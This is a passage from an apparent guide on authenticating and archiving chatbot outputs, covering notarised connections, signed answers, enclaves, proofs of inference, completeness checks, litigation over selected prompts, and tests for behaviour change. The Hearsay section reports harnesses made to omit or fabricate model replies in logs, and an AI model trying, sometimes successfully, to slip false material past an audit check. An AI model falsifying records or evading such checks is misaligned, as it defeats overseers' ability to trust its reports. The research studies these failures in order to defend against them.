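The reader has to trust that the two collectors didn't conspire and didn't make the same mistake, such as buying access through the same reseller. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, cites an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The audit found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints it tested failed a check of the model's identity. Two collectors who used one of these services could agree perfectly and both be wrong about the provider. Even with direct access, agreement supports a claim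 about how the chatbot behaved that week but can't show that any single record is genuine.

### A notary in the connection

To vouch for a single record, a third party called the notary has to join the connection that produced it. The notary is a computer run by someone other than the collector. The idea dates to an April 2013 post on a Bitcoin forum, according to TLSNotary (2025).

In the project's more secure mode, the collector connects to the provider as usual, but the collector and the notary each hold only part of the session key. In the toy example, the collector might hold 15 and the notary 22, which add up to 37. They compute each tag together using multi-party computation (MPC), a family of methods for calculating with secret numbers without sharing them. With only 15, the collector can't work out the tag for a forged "No". At the end the notary, which never sees the question or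 the answer, signs a value that fixes the contents of the exchange without revealing them. The collector can then show the text to anyone.

Proxy mode is faster than MPC mode. The notary relays the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy. Afterwards the collector supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the notary that the text matches the traffic without revealing the keys. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) points out that the provider sees the notary's internet address instead of the collector's. This is a drawback for an archive because the provider may block that address or treat it differently. In MPC mode the provider sees only an ordinary connection from the collector. Proxy mode also fails if an attacker can redirect the notary to a fake server.

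TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives times for a one-kilobyte request with a two-kilobyte response. Over a home cable connection, MPC mode took 14.5 seconds and proxy mode took 1.6. Over fibre, they took 3.6 and 1.0 seconds. Notarising the running example's 40,000 answers in MPC mode over cable would take 161 of the week's 168 hours if the program sent one question at a time. MPC mode also uploads about 30 megabytes per exchange, or 1.2 terabytes a week. Notarising only the 2,000 answers to the voting questions would take about eight hours and upload about 60 gigabytes, which a small archive can manage.

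*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) tested notarised connections on live chatbot APIs. A notarised question to one of Mistral's small models took 2.93 seconds, compared with 0.90 seconds for a direct one. The extra time depended on the length of the exchange, not the size of the model. The public notary they used accepted at most 4 kilobytes of upload per session, which is enough for a question about voting but far too little for the long Wikipedia pages that AI Watchman sends.

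Because a notary vouches for the request as well as the answer, it also protects against a forger who tells the real chatbot to give a false answer and then deletes that instruction from the saved request. However, the collector has to hide the API's secret key before publishing the exchange, and the feature that hides the key could also hide an instruction. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that a genuine passage can mislead when revealed out of context. Readers should therefore accept a notarised record only if the secret key is the only thing hidden.

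The bigger weakness is that a conspiring notary and collector could invent a whole session, so a notary's signature convinces only people who trust the notary. A notary run by the collector is useless to everyone else. TLSNotary suggests requiring separate signatures from several independent notaries. This works well for a bank balance, which should be the same in every session, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so several notaries could vouch for the same answer only by sharing the role within one session. The project says this is not yet practical. A collector can get some of the benefit by dividing the 20 weekly requests among four notaries and letting readers compare the rates across notaries.

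These methods don't need the provider's agreement, but the provider could block them. TLSNotary released its first beta version on 14 November 2026. As of May, the project's roadmap, PSE's *TLSNotary*, listed support for TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol, as paused. A provider that stopped accepting TLS 1.2 would block TLSNotary, perhaps unintentionally. DECO's design covers both versions.

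When notarisation works correctly, the record proves that a server with the provider's certificate sent these bytes in reply to this request. It contains no evidence about which model generated the reply.

### Answers signed by the provider

If the provider signed its answers, the collector wouldn't need a notary. Guan describes how existing APIs could add signatures without changing anything else. The collector's program requests a signature and includes a random number, which helps expose a reused signature. The provider returns the usual answer with a signature that covers hashes of the request and the answer. If the answer arrives in pieces, their hashes form a chain that starts from the hash of the request, so a missing or reordered piece breaks the chain. The program can also mark the signature as required, in which case a provider that can't sign should return an error instead of an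 unsigned answer.

Computing a signature takes far less time than writing an answer, so cost is not the obstacle.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) rejects signed receipts because they are statements by the party whose cheating the user wants to detect. This is a good objection if the provider may have run a cheaper model, since a dishonest provider would sign that model's answer just as readily. It has much less force in the voter's case, where the company denies sending the answer and its own signature would contradict it. The company could claim that someone had stolen its signing key, but that would be hard to sustain if the collector had anchored the signed answer in May, long before anyone reported a theft.

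Guan notes that a signature doesn't show whether the answer is true, whether a hidden prompt influenced it, or which weights produced it.

No large provider appears to sign its API answers in this way in 2026. AEX is a prototype that Guan tested on simulated services. Providers have a reason to hesitate, because every signed answer could be used as evidence against them. Until they start signing, the only confirmation from a provider is likely to come from its internal logs, which a court may order it to disclose.

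### Hardware that vouches for the model

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the chip seals off, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what runs inside. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and can sign that hash with a key that never leaves the chip, a process called remote attestation. Bicakci lists three checks for the recipient of the signed report: the signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the hash must match a software version the recipient trusts, and the report must respond to a fresh challenge, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

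In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of the language model Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, inside an enclave on Amazon's cloud. In their design, every answer comes with a signed report that links the hashes of the model, the question and the answer. An archive of such reports would be excellent evidence of a change to the model, because the company could hardly deny one if the model's hash differed between May and June.

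The prototype was slow, mostly because Amazon's enclaves could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run large models. It generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, so a 500-token answer would take about four and a half minutes. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the GPU price of $0.12. The paper gives a factor of 21.7, which matches the gap between an ordinary processor and a GPU before adding the cost of the enclave. At these prices, the 20 million tokens in a week of the running example would cost $1,160 instead of $24.

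Newer hardware has removed most of this penalty. Some GPUs now support enclaves, and *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 20% on one Nvidia GPU. But readers still have to trust the chip maker and the security of its design, and researchers keep finding attacks on enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a run on several makers' chips so that readers can choose which maker to trust. Song adds that the approach doesn't extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

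Running the model in an enclave is the only method that a big company already sells for proving which model ran. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure runs a language model this way and publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt. Anthropic has published a technical approach to the same problem. Neither would help the voter unless her chatbot ran on such a system.

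Collectors can also use an enclave without the provider's help by running a relay inside it. The chip certifies the relay's code, and the relay signs whatever the provider sends. This proves the same thing as a notarised connection and is much faster. In tests by Grigor and colleagues, a relay added at most 18% to the average time per question. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, Wang and Tian (2026) built a relay for gateways, which pass requests on to a choice of providers, and completed 30 live requests with it. Peer, a payments service, recently moved from notarised connections to an enclave and cut the time for its checks from about 30 seconds to less than one second, according to TLSNotary, which would have preferred Peer to keep using notarised connections.

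The relay handles the collector's secret key in readable form, so a broken enclave could leak it. That risk is tolerable for an archive because the panel's questions aren't very sensitive and the collector can replace a stolen key. For the running example, it would be reasonable to send all 40,000 questions through a relay and also use a notary in MPC mode for some of the voting questions. If the chip turned out to have a flaw, the notarised answers would still count as evidence. The relay's address should stay fixed, for the same reason as the collector's location.

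### Proof of the computation

In principle, a provider could prove mathematically that a given model computed a given answer, without revealing the model. The main problem has been the amount of computing required. Grigor and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes 100 to 10,000 times as long as the computation itself. Also, most systems prove that the answer came from a version of the model rewritten in whole numbers, which providers don't run.

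Guo and colleagues reduce the work by having the provider prove only a random sample of answers. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, a value much like a hash that fixes the model without revealing it. A model scores the possible tokens before choosing each one, and the provider returns a commitment to these scores with every answer. An auditor asks questions like any other user and announces the audit only after an answer arrives. The provider must then rerun the committed model at full precision on the same tokens and prove how far the new scores are from the original ones.

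Rounding makes even honest runs differ a little, but dishonest runs differ more. The researchers turned the scores into probabilities and measured the distance between the two sets on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens in honest runs of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 1.7% when they ran the model at lower precision to save money, and 11% when they substituted an 8-billion-parameter model.

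One answer is rarely enough to catch a provider that has only lowered the precision. If the provider cheats on a share *α* of requests and the test detects a dishonest answer with probability *d*, the number of audits needed to keep the chance of missing the cheating down to *η* is

*N* = ln *η* / ln(1 − *αd*)

For *α* = 0.1, *d* = 0.01 and *η* = 0.05, this gives about 3,000 audits. The test caught a substituted model at least 42% of the time, and setting *d* to 0.42 reduces the number to about 70. The collector in the running example sends each system 8,000 questions a week, so either number is feasible.

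Keeping the scores slowed the provider's service by 1% or less, but each audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary one. Guo and colleagues say their method needs no trusted hardware, but their prototype produced its proofs inside an Intel enclave, and purely mathematical proofs would take a good deal more computation. The provider may delete the stored scores after a set time, and no proof can be produced after that, so anyone building an archive would have to request the proof straight away and save it with the record.

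Song goes further and produces a mathematical proof for an individual answer from a closed model. The provider commits to its weights, hidden prompts and rules for choosing tokens, then runs the model as usual. Afterwards, a separate program proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation match the commitment. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer in about 10 milliseconds. For an archive, the commitment might be more useful than the proofs, because it covers the hidden prompts as well as the model. If the provider published a new commitment between May and June, outsiders would know that the configuration had changed.

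These proofs still take a lot of computing time and storage. One for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, took 450 seconds on a GPU and filled 8 megabytes. At that rate, the running example would need 5,000 GPU hours and about 320 gigabytes a week. Song writes that at the default settings, a provider could also cheat by skipping just under half of the computation or replacing just under half of the tokens and still pass. Lowering this limit to a tenth multiplies the resources needed for a proof by about 6.6.

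A commitment can show that the provider kept using the same model, which matters most in a dispute about change, but it can't show that this is the model the provider advertises. Both papers tested their methods on open-weight models, and no large provider appears to offer either method.

### Running the model again

A more obvious check is to ask the same model the same question again and compare the answers. But the answers can't be expected to match exactly, even with an open-weight model. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, and even without that randomness, tiny rounding differences between machines can change one token, after which the rest of the answer may change too.

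The checker can get around this by feeding the model the recorded answer and checking the probability it gives each token. If the model begins its answer to the Georgia question with "No" 60% of the time, and the other tokens in the recorded sentence are similarly likely, the record is plausible. If "No" has a probability of one in a million, either the record is false or something, such as a hidden prompt, influenced the answer.

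TOPLOC and Token-DiFR, both from 2025, are more precise versions of this check. In TOPLOC the provider supplies a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which the checker recomputes. Token-DiFR compares the recorded tokens with those from a new run that uses the same random seed, the number that determines the random draws. Song notes that such methods work when the checker has the weights, the full text given to the model and the seed. Customers of a closed model never have all three.

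Re-running has a more basic limit as evidence of origin, because it can't show that the provider's server sent an answer, only that a model could have written it. With an open-weight model, a dishonest collector could generate answers on their own computer until a bad one came up, then attribute it to the provider. That answer would pass the check because the right model did write it. A notary or a relay solves this problem.

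Re-running a question on a closed model is easiest before the provider retires that version. If the May record names a dated version that the provider still offers in June, the reporter can ask it the question again then. Once the version is retired, only the provider can run it, and only if it has kept the weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That promise is valuable, but it doesn't by itself let outsiders query the models. A fair re-run would also need the system prompt, filters and software from May. The provider could also run the wrong model, by accident or deliberately, unless it had published a hash of the weights while the model was in service. A collector can reasonably ask providers for such a hash now, since producing it takes almost no effort and reveals practically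 nothing about the model.

| Remedy | What it proves | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent collectors | The service gave answers of this kind, at roughly this rate, in this period | Other collectors |
| Notary in the connection | The provider's server sent these bytes in reply to this request | A notary that readers trust |
| Relay in an enclave | The same as a notary | A chip maker that readers trust |
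| Provider's signature | The provider vouched for this answer to this request | The provider |
| Model in an enclave | A model with this hash computed this answer | The provider and a chip maker that readers trust |
| Sampled proofs (IMMACULATE) | The provider isn't replacing or degrading its committed model on a large share of requests | The provider, soon after each audited answer |
| Proof of one answer (FlashProve-Next) | The provider has a computation that yields this answer and fits its committed model and prompts, within set limits | The provider |
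| Re-running an open-weight model | This model could have written this answer | Nobody for a basic check; the provider for hidden prompts, seeds or fingerprints |
| Re-running a closed model | The preserved model could have written this answer | The provider, which must have kept the weights and the software around them |

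## Showing that nothing was left out

The Georgia record of 12 May is number 5 of that week's 20 records. Suppose the company's lawyer accepts that the chatbot gave this answer on that day and that nobody has edited it since. The lawyer can still ask about the other 19, because the Georgia record would pass every check on its origin, date and integrity even if the collector had deleted them.

### Why completeness is harder than integrity

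A checker finds an edit by comparing a record with its hash, but a missing record leaves nothing to compare. An anchor can reveal the removal only if the collector lodged it before removing the record. *CATP* (2026), which describes a tool for authorising and logging what AI agents do, reports a simple test of this. The log was a hash chain of 600 entries, with outside copies of its hash from entries 200 and 400. An auditor could detect that the log had been cut to its first 350 entries, because those entries can't reproduce the hash from entry 400. A log cut to its first 550 entries passed every check, because the last outside copy was from entry 400. In the same way, a collector who anchors an archive each midnight could collect an inconvenient answer during the day and delete it before midnight without being detected.

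Never saving the answer is even easier. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out in its review of tamper-evident logs that a verifier has nothing to check if nobody wrote the event to disk. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their log, which protects only the events that reach it.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that a cleverer check of the same records can't solve the problem. If two possible histories would leave identical records, any rule that reads only those records must give the same verdict in both. When a claim is true in one history and false in the other, a verdict of "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them, so a rule that never makes a mistake has to answer "undecidable".

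An archive might hold two wrong answers to the Georgia question as evidence that the chatbot usually got it wrong in May. The collector may have asked only twice, or may have asked 20 times, got 18 right answers, and saved only the two wrong ones. The files, hashes, signatures and anchors could be identical in both cases, so even an expert would need outside evidence to tell which happened, such as a published plan to ask 20 times or a bill for 20 queries.

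An incomplete archive can still refute a claim that something always or never happens. In an example invented by Zhao and colleagues, a firm says that a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. If the log of approvals is complete, one such email without an approval refutes this, even if other records are missing. If the company says its chatbot never tells independents in Georgia that they can't vote in the primary, one authenticated answer saying so refutes the claim, whatever happened to the other 19.

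Only a complete archive can support a claim about how often the chatbot is wrong, and only for the questions the collector asked, since nobody outside the company sees what the chatbot told everyone else. The voter can use a single record to show that the chatbot could give the answer she remembers. A campaign group would need far more evidence to show that the chatbot was misleading most voters who asked.

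### An outside log catches what a hash chain misses

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the difference on AI coding agents. Such an agent runs on software called a harness, which passes messages between the model and the computer and records what happened. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness's record and then made the harness write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because the harness had computed the hashes from the false record.

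A separate program had logged everything that passed between the harness and the model. The researchers compared this log with the harness's own record in both directions. Anything only in the separate log was an omission, and anything only in the harness's record was a fabrication. The comparison caught all 28 omissions and fabrications.

That was their easiest test, since they knew what was false. In a harder test, they set the comparison rules before doing 84 more runs with another company's model. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

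Reading the records more carefully did not reliably reveal a missing reply. The researchers asked two AI models whether records from the first test were faithful accounts. One model rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest records. The other rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest records.

The study found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, lost content without anyone tampering with it. When the model sent several commands in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. A collector's program that throws away badly formatted answers would leave the same kind of gap in an archive.

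The check must also catch copies. The researchers let an AI model study their rules and try to get false material accepted. Newly written text never worked, but all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the record did, because the check tested only whether the outside log contained that sentence. A collector could likewise save one genuine wrong answer three times and count it as three. Letting each entry in the outside log match only one record in the archive prevents this. With a rule like this, the researchers caught all 50 attempts in the next round.

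### How little one exhibit says about frequency

If a chatbot gives a certain answer with probability *p* each time, and the askings are independent, the chance of seeing that answer at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model gives an embarrassing answer 1% of the time, the chance of seeing that answer at least once in 300 independent runs is 95%, so someone who wants it can almost count on getting it in an afternoon.

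If a chatbot gets a question wrong 1% of the time, a person who asks it up to 300 times and shows only a wrong answer will have one to show in 95% of cases. With a chatbot that gets the question wrong half the time, they will practically always have one. A wrong answer found this way is only about 1.05 times as likely with the worse chatbot, so it hardly helps to tell the two apart. If the person had announced a single try in advance and shown whatever came back, a wrong answer would have been 50 times as likely with the worse chatbot, even though the screenshot could be identical.

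A large archive makes selection even easier. If an archive collects 40,000 answers a week, something that happens once in 10,000 answers will turn up in about 98% of weeks.

The formula can also support the company's case. If a harmful answer never appears in 300 tries, its true rate is probably below 1%. But this is only good evidence if the archive contains all 300 answers, and a company that ran the test itself would have an obvious reason to leave out any harmful ones.

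### Disputes over selected outputs

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. Exhibit J of its complaint contained 100 examples of GPT-4 producing text from *Times* articles. OpenAI replied in a blog post that the newspaper might have "intentionally manipulated prompts" and picked its examples from many attempts, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) said that the *Times* had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products, and that getting these "highly anomalous results" had taken tens of thousands of attempts. It also objected that the *Times* had put parts of the articles in its prompts and hadn't disclosed its settings or whether it had used a system prompt.

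In its *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2024), The New York Times called the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false". The newspaper said it had simply given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of its articles, and that it had to test the model this way because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data.

Both sides have a point, because they are arguing about different claims. A model won't reproduce several paragraphs of an article by luck, so a few authenticated examples could show that it had memorised the text, even if they took 20,000 attempts. For that claim, the missing settings matter more than the failed attempts, since a system prompt could have contained the article. But the number of attempts matters a great deal for OpenAI's other argument, that ordinary people don't and can't use ChatGPT as a substitute for a subscription. The parties were still fighting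 over the record two years later, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had asked the judge to order the *Times* to hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit.

The same problem is central to a lawsuit over social media. In November 2023 Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, published screenshots of ads for Apple, IBM and other companies next to pro-Nazi posts on X. X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2023) alleges that Media Matters produced these pairings with an account that followed only 30 others, all extremists or big advertisers. X says that Media Matters then scrolled and refreshed until the account was seeing 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as a typical user. By X's count, the pairings made up about one in 110 million of that day's ad views and other impressions. The article didn't mention how the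 pairings were produced or how rare they were.

Media Matters answered that its report was "substantially true" and that X never accused it of fabricating the images, according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Media Matters Over Brand Safety Report*. In August 2024 a federal judge in Texas let the case go ahead (Scarcella, Reuters, *Media Matters must face X's lawsuit over report about ads*). That ruling did not decide who was right. In April 2026 the judge was still settling which documents Media Matters had to hand over (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*).

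X's figure is less damning than it looks because it divides by everything that X showed anyone that day, and most feeds probably contained no pro-Nazi posts. An advertiser might reasonably want to know how often ads appear beside such posts when somebody sees them. Media Matters could have helped to answer that by publishing how it set up the account, how many times it refreshed the page and how many ads it saw in total.

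### Must a party disclose the prompts that failed?

American courts have mostly let lawyers withhold their failed prompts. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors sued over the use of their books to train ChatGPT and attached prompts and the resulting summaries to their complaint. OpenAI asked for the account settings and for the results that the authors had left out. The authors relied on the work-product rule, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. OpenAI argued that they gave up this protection when they published the results they liked. In June 2024 a magistrate judge sided with OpenAI and ordered the authors to produce everything, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2024).

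The district judge reversed this in August. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) quotes the judge's description of the prompts as "queries crafted by counsel" that reveal how the lawyers thought about questioning ChatGPT. Such material gets stronger protection than plain facts. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024) adds that the judge did not think OpenAI had shown a compelling need for the material.

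*Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), an order from the same federal district, took a similar view but left more room for disclosure. Music publishers had accused Anthropic of training Claude on song lyrics, and they produced the 4,659 prompts and answers they relied on. Anthropic wanted the rest, arguing that the publishers' claims about how easily and widely Claude infringed would fail if their successes had taken "hundreds of unsuccessful attempts". The judge agreed that failed prompts are work product and found the request too broad. But the publishers had so far cited their outputs only as examples, and the judge left Anthropic free to ask again for specific facts. A party that starts to argue from how often a model produces such outputs may therefore have to disclose more.

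The same order shows how a court can avoid selection. The publishers also wanted to know how often Claude's real users asked about lyrics, so the judge ordered Anthropic to hand over 5 million randomly chosen prompts with their answers. Both sides expected about 6 in 100,000 prompts to concern lyrics, or about 300 in the sample. With a count of 300, the estimated rate should be within about 11% of the true rate 19 times out of 20.

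In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI offered to produce only the user conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, out of a sample of 20 million. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order to produce the whole sample, with users' identities removed, according to the National Law Review (2026). The National Law Review also notes that when one side runs the search, the other may say it can't check whether the results are complete.

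Archive collectors shouldn't expect the protection that the authors in *Tremblay* got. A collector who started work before any dispute was probably not preparing for a lawsuit. If the collector testifies as an expert, the other side may be able to see the prompts anyway, as a court ruled in a 2026 case described by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Even if collectors could withhold failed prompts, doing so wouldn't show readers that there were few of them.

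### Deciding in advance what should exist

The best defence is to publish a plan before the first question goes out, so that a missing record leaves a visible gap. Zhao and colleagues say that a claim can be checked only if four things are specified: the policy being applied, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. They want all four fixed before anyone reaches a verdict. Adapted to an archive, an entry in the plan might look like this:

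- **Claim to test:** system B answers question 137, on Georgia's primary, wrongly in more than half of the planned askings, under version 3 of the scoring rules.
- **Scope:** 20 askings in week 20 of 2026, at listed times and with listed settings.
- **Records:** the collector's raw captures and the provider's own usage count.
- **Rule:** a missing answer counts as correct.

The collector should anchor the plan and publish it, giving only a hash of any questions held back. Dai, Yang and colleagues did something similar when they registered 59 predictions for their later experiments. Of these, 45 held, and they report all 14 that failed, which makes the 45 more believable.

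Numbering the records exposes omissions, as in *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of AI agents do. The numbers must be assigned to the planned queries rather than to the answers, because a program that numbers answers as they arrive will produce an unbroken series no matter how many queries fail.

The program should write a start entry to disk before it sends each query. This follows *No Decision Without a Record*, where the software blocks an agent's action until the record is safely stored. If the program crashes while waiting for a reply, the start entry shows that it had probably sent the query. The program should then record one of a few fixed outcomes for every query: an answer, a refusal, an error, a timeout or "not sent". The plan should also limit retries and require the program to keep every attempt. Otherwise a collector could dismiss each good answer as a glitch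 and retry until a bad one comes back.

None of this stops a collector from filling the panel with questions the chatbot is known to get wrong. Choosing some questions by public randomness helps. The collector publishes a pool of, say, 5,000 questions, ideally written by someone else or taken from real searches. Each Monday, the program combines the hash of the first Bitcoin block after midnight with each question's number, hashes the result, and picks the 20 questions with the lowest values. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody could have predicted its result on Sunday. If the chatbot gets 30% of the fixed panel wrong but only 5% of the random questions, the panel is harder than the pool.

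Outsiders can use the same method to check the archive. A university could pick 100 of the week's planned numbers at random and ask for the full records. If the collector had lost 3% of the week's records without disclosing it, the university would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing record.

### Checking the archive against someone else's record

A numbered log is still the collector's own account, so it needs to be compared with a record that the collector doesn't write. Zhao and colleagues describe a signed log that passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail server lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, someone may have removed the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. To avoid that last doubt, the archive should have a separate account with each provider and use it only for collecting outputs.

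The provider's bill is the simplest outside record. It normally gives the number of tokens, and some providers also show the number of requests. If the archive has 20 answers and the provider counted 23 requests, the collector has to explain the missing three. An outsider should see the figures directly, because a collector can edit a screenshot of a usage page as easily as one of a chat. A notarised connection to the usage page would also work.

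Counting requests does not catch a substituted answer. A collector could ask the Georgia question from a second, secret account until a wrong answer came up, then replace a correct answer with it. The total would still be 20. To catch this, the outsider has to compare individual requests by their identifiers or, better still, their contents. Dai, Yang and colleagues did this for 708 calls to one provider's model. The provider had stored a copy of each call, and every copy matched the researchers' outside log byte for byte. If customers can delete these stored copies, an outsider should fetch them soon after each round.

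A second collector helps explain gaps. If both collectors got nothing but errors from system D between 14:00 and 14:20 on Tuesday, the provider probably had an outage. If only one did, the fault is more likely on that collector's side.

No outside record can rule out secret tests, because a collector might try hundreds of questions on another account before writing the panel. But the collector can't add those trials to the published series unnoticed if the plan, the numbers and the provider's copies all have to agree.

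### A week with 37 missing records

Suppose in week 20 the collector planned 40,000 queries and saved an outcome for 39,963: 39,612 answers, 228 refusals and 123 errors that remained after the permitted retries. The other 37 query numbers have no outcome. The collector compares them with the start entries and with each provider's count minus logged retries.

| Missing queries | Start entry? | In the provider's count? | Likely explanation |
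|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to system D, Tuesday 14:02 to 14:20 | Yes | Yes | The collector's server restarted before saving the answers |
| 11 to system A, late on Sunday | No | No | The program reached its spending limit and stopped |
| 4 to system B, all on the Georgia question | Yes | Yes | None yet |

Thirty-seven missing records hardly affect the overall error rate. If 2,400 of the saved answers are wrong, the share of planned queries with a wrong answer is 6.00% if none of the missing answers were wrong and 6.09% if all of them were. The missing records matter much more for rare behaviour. If a dangerous answer appears five times in the saved records, the true number could be from 5 to 42.

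The four gaps in the Georgia queries look suspicious. If the 37 gaps had fallen at random, the probability of four or more landing among those 20 queries would be about one in 340 million. Even allowing for the 2,000 pairs of question and system where such a cluster could have appeared, the probability is only about one in 170,000, so something other than chance caused this one. The collector may have deleted four correct answers, or the program may have a fault that discards answers in a certain format, as SWE-agent did.

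The collector should publish the table, gaps included, with week 20's anchor and ask the provider for its copies of the four missing answers. The collector shouldn't fill the gaps by repeating the queries the following week, because the new answers wouldn't be evidence of how the model answered in week 20. Any extra queries need their own numbers.

If there are no copies, the archive can still support a weaker claim. Suppose 14 of the 16 saved Georgia answers are wrong. Depending on the four missing answers, the chatbot was wrong 14 to 18 of the 20 times it was asked, or 70% to 90% of the time. The plan counts missing answers as correct, so the figure to compare with June is 14 out of 20, which is still more than half.

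## Testing whether behaviour has changed

The collector can compare two well-documented weeks in the archive. Suppose system B refuses to answer one of the voting questions 2 times out of 20 in a week of May and 9 times out of 20 in a week of June. The system may have changed, but the counts would vary from week to week even if nobody had touched it. To judge whether it changed, the collector first needs to know how large this ordinary variation is.

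### Why an unchanged system gives different answers

Most of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens. If a chatbot refuses a question 10% of the time and is asked it 20 times a week, it will never refuse in about 12% of weeks and will refuse four or more times in about 13%.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but outputs can still vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature zero GPT-4o mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time, and a small Llama model less than a tenth of the time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits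 and adds 4 to 1,230 twice gets 1,230, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,240. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the model adds its numbers. This rarely matters, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one the model picks. A forum post about the article, with the same title, reports a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers. After the researchers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 runs gave the same answer.

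Requests may also go to different machines. OpenAI's older API attaches a label to each answer, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), Ristea and Mavroudis sent an identical request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. They got between 37 and 223 different labels per name, even for names pinned to a dated version, and no label accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the label covers, and many of these differences may have no visible effect, so a new label is weak evidence that behaviour has changed.

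When search is switched on, changes to web pages add further variation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that no setting in the model can prevent this.

Asking the same version the same questions twice measures the ordinary variation directly. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, and 27% of the opinions differed. Only 2.8% and 7.0% differed between two runs of the same version, so chance can't explain most of the difference between versions. An archive that asks every question 20 times can measure the ordinary variation each week by comparing the odd-numbered answers with the even-numbered ones.

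### One question in two weeks

Fisher's exact test suits small counts like 2 and 9 out of 20. The two weeks contain 40 answers, 11 of them refusals. If the system didn't change, those 11 refusals could have fallen in either week, as if someone had shuffled the 40 answers and dealt 20 to each. The probability that May gets exactly *k* of them is

P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × C(20, 11 − *k*) / C(40, 11)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This gives 0.0138 for two refusals in May, 0.0016 for one and 0.0001 for none, a total of 0.0155. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.031. In other words, an unchanged system would produce a difference at least this large in about 3% of comparisons. (This is not the same as a 3% probability that the system is unchanged, which also depends on how often systems change.)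 By custom, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Nine refusals in June meet that standard, but eight would not have, with a p-value of 0.065.

If the collector had announced a test of this one question in advance, a p-value of 0.031 would be fair evidence of a change. But the running example runs 2,000 tests a week, one for each of 400 questions on five systems. At the 5% level, we would expect up to 100 false alarms in a week when nothing changed. The real number is usually lower because, with small counts, the test gives false alarms less than 5% of the time. If every system refused every question 10% of the time, there would still be about 24 false alarms a week, enough for a hostile campaign to publish several false stories a day.

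The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses it in its method for detecting changed models. With 2,000 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05 / 2,000 = 0.000025. Starting from 2 refusals in 20, the June count would have to reach 16 to be significant. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given week to at most 5%, but it makes real changes much harder to detect. If the true refusal rate had risen to 45%, the chance of seeing 16 or more refusals in a week would be only about 0.15%.

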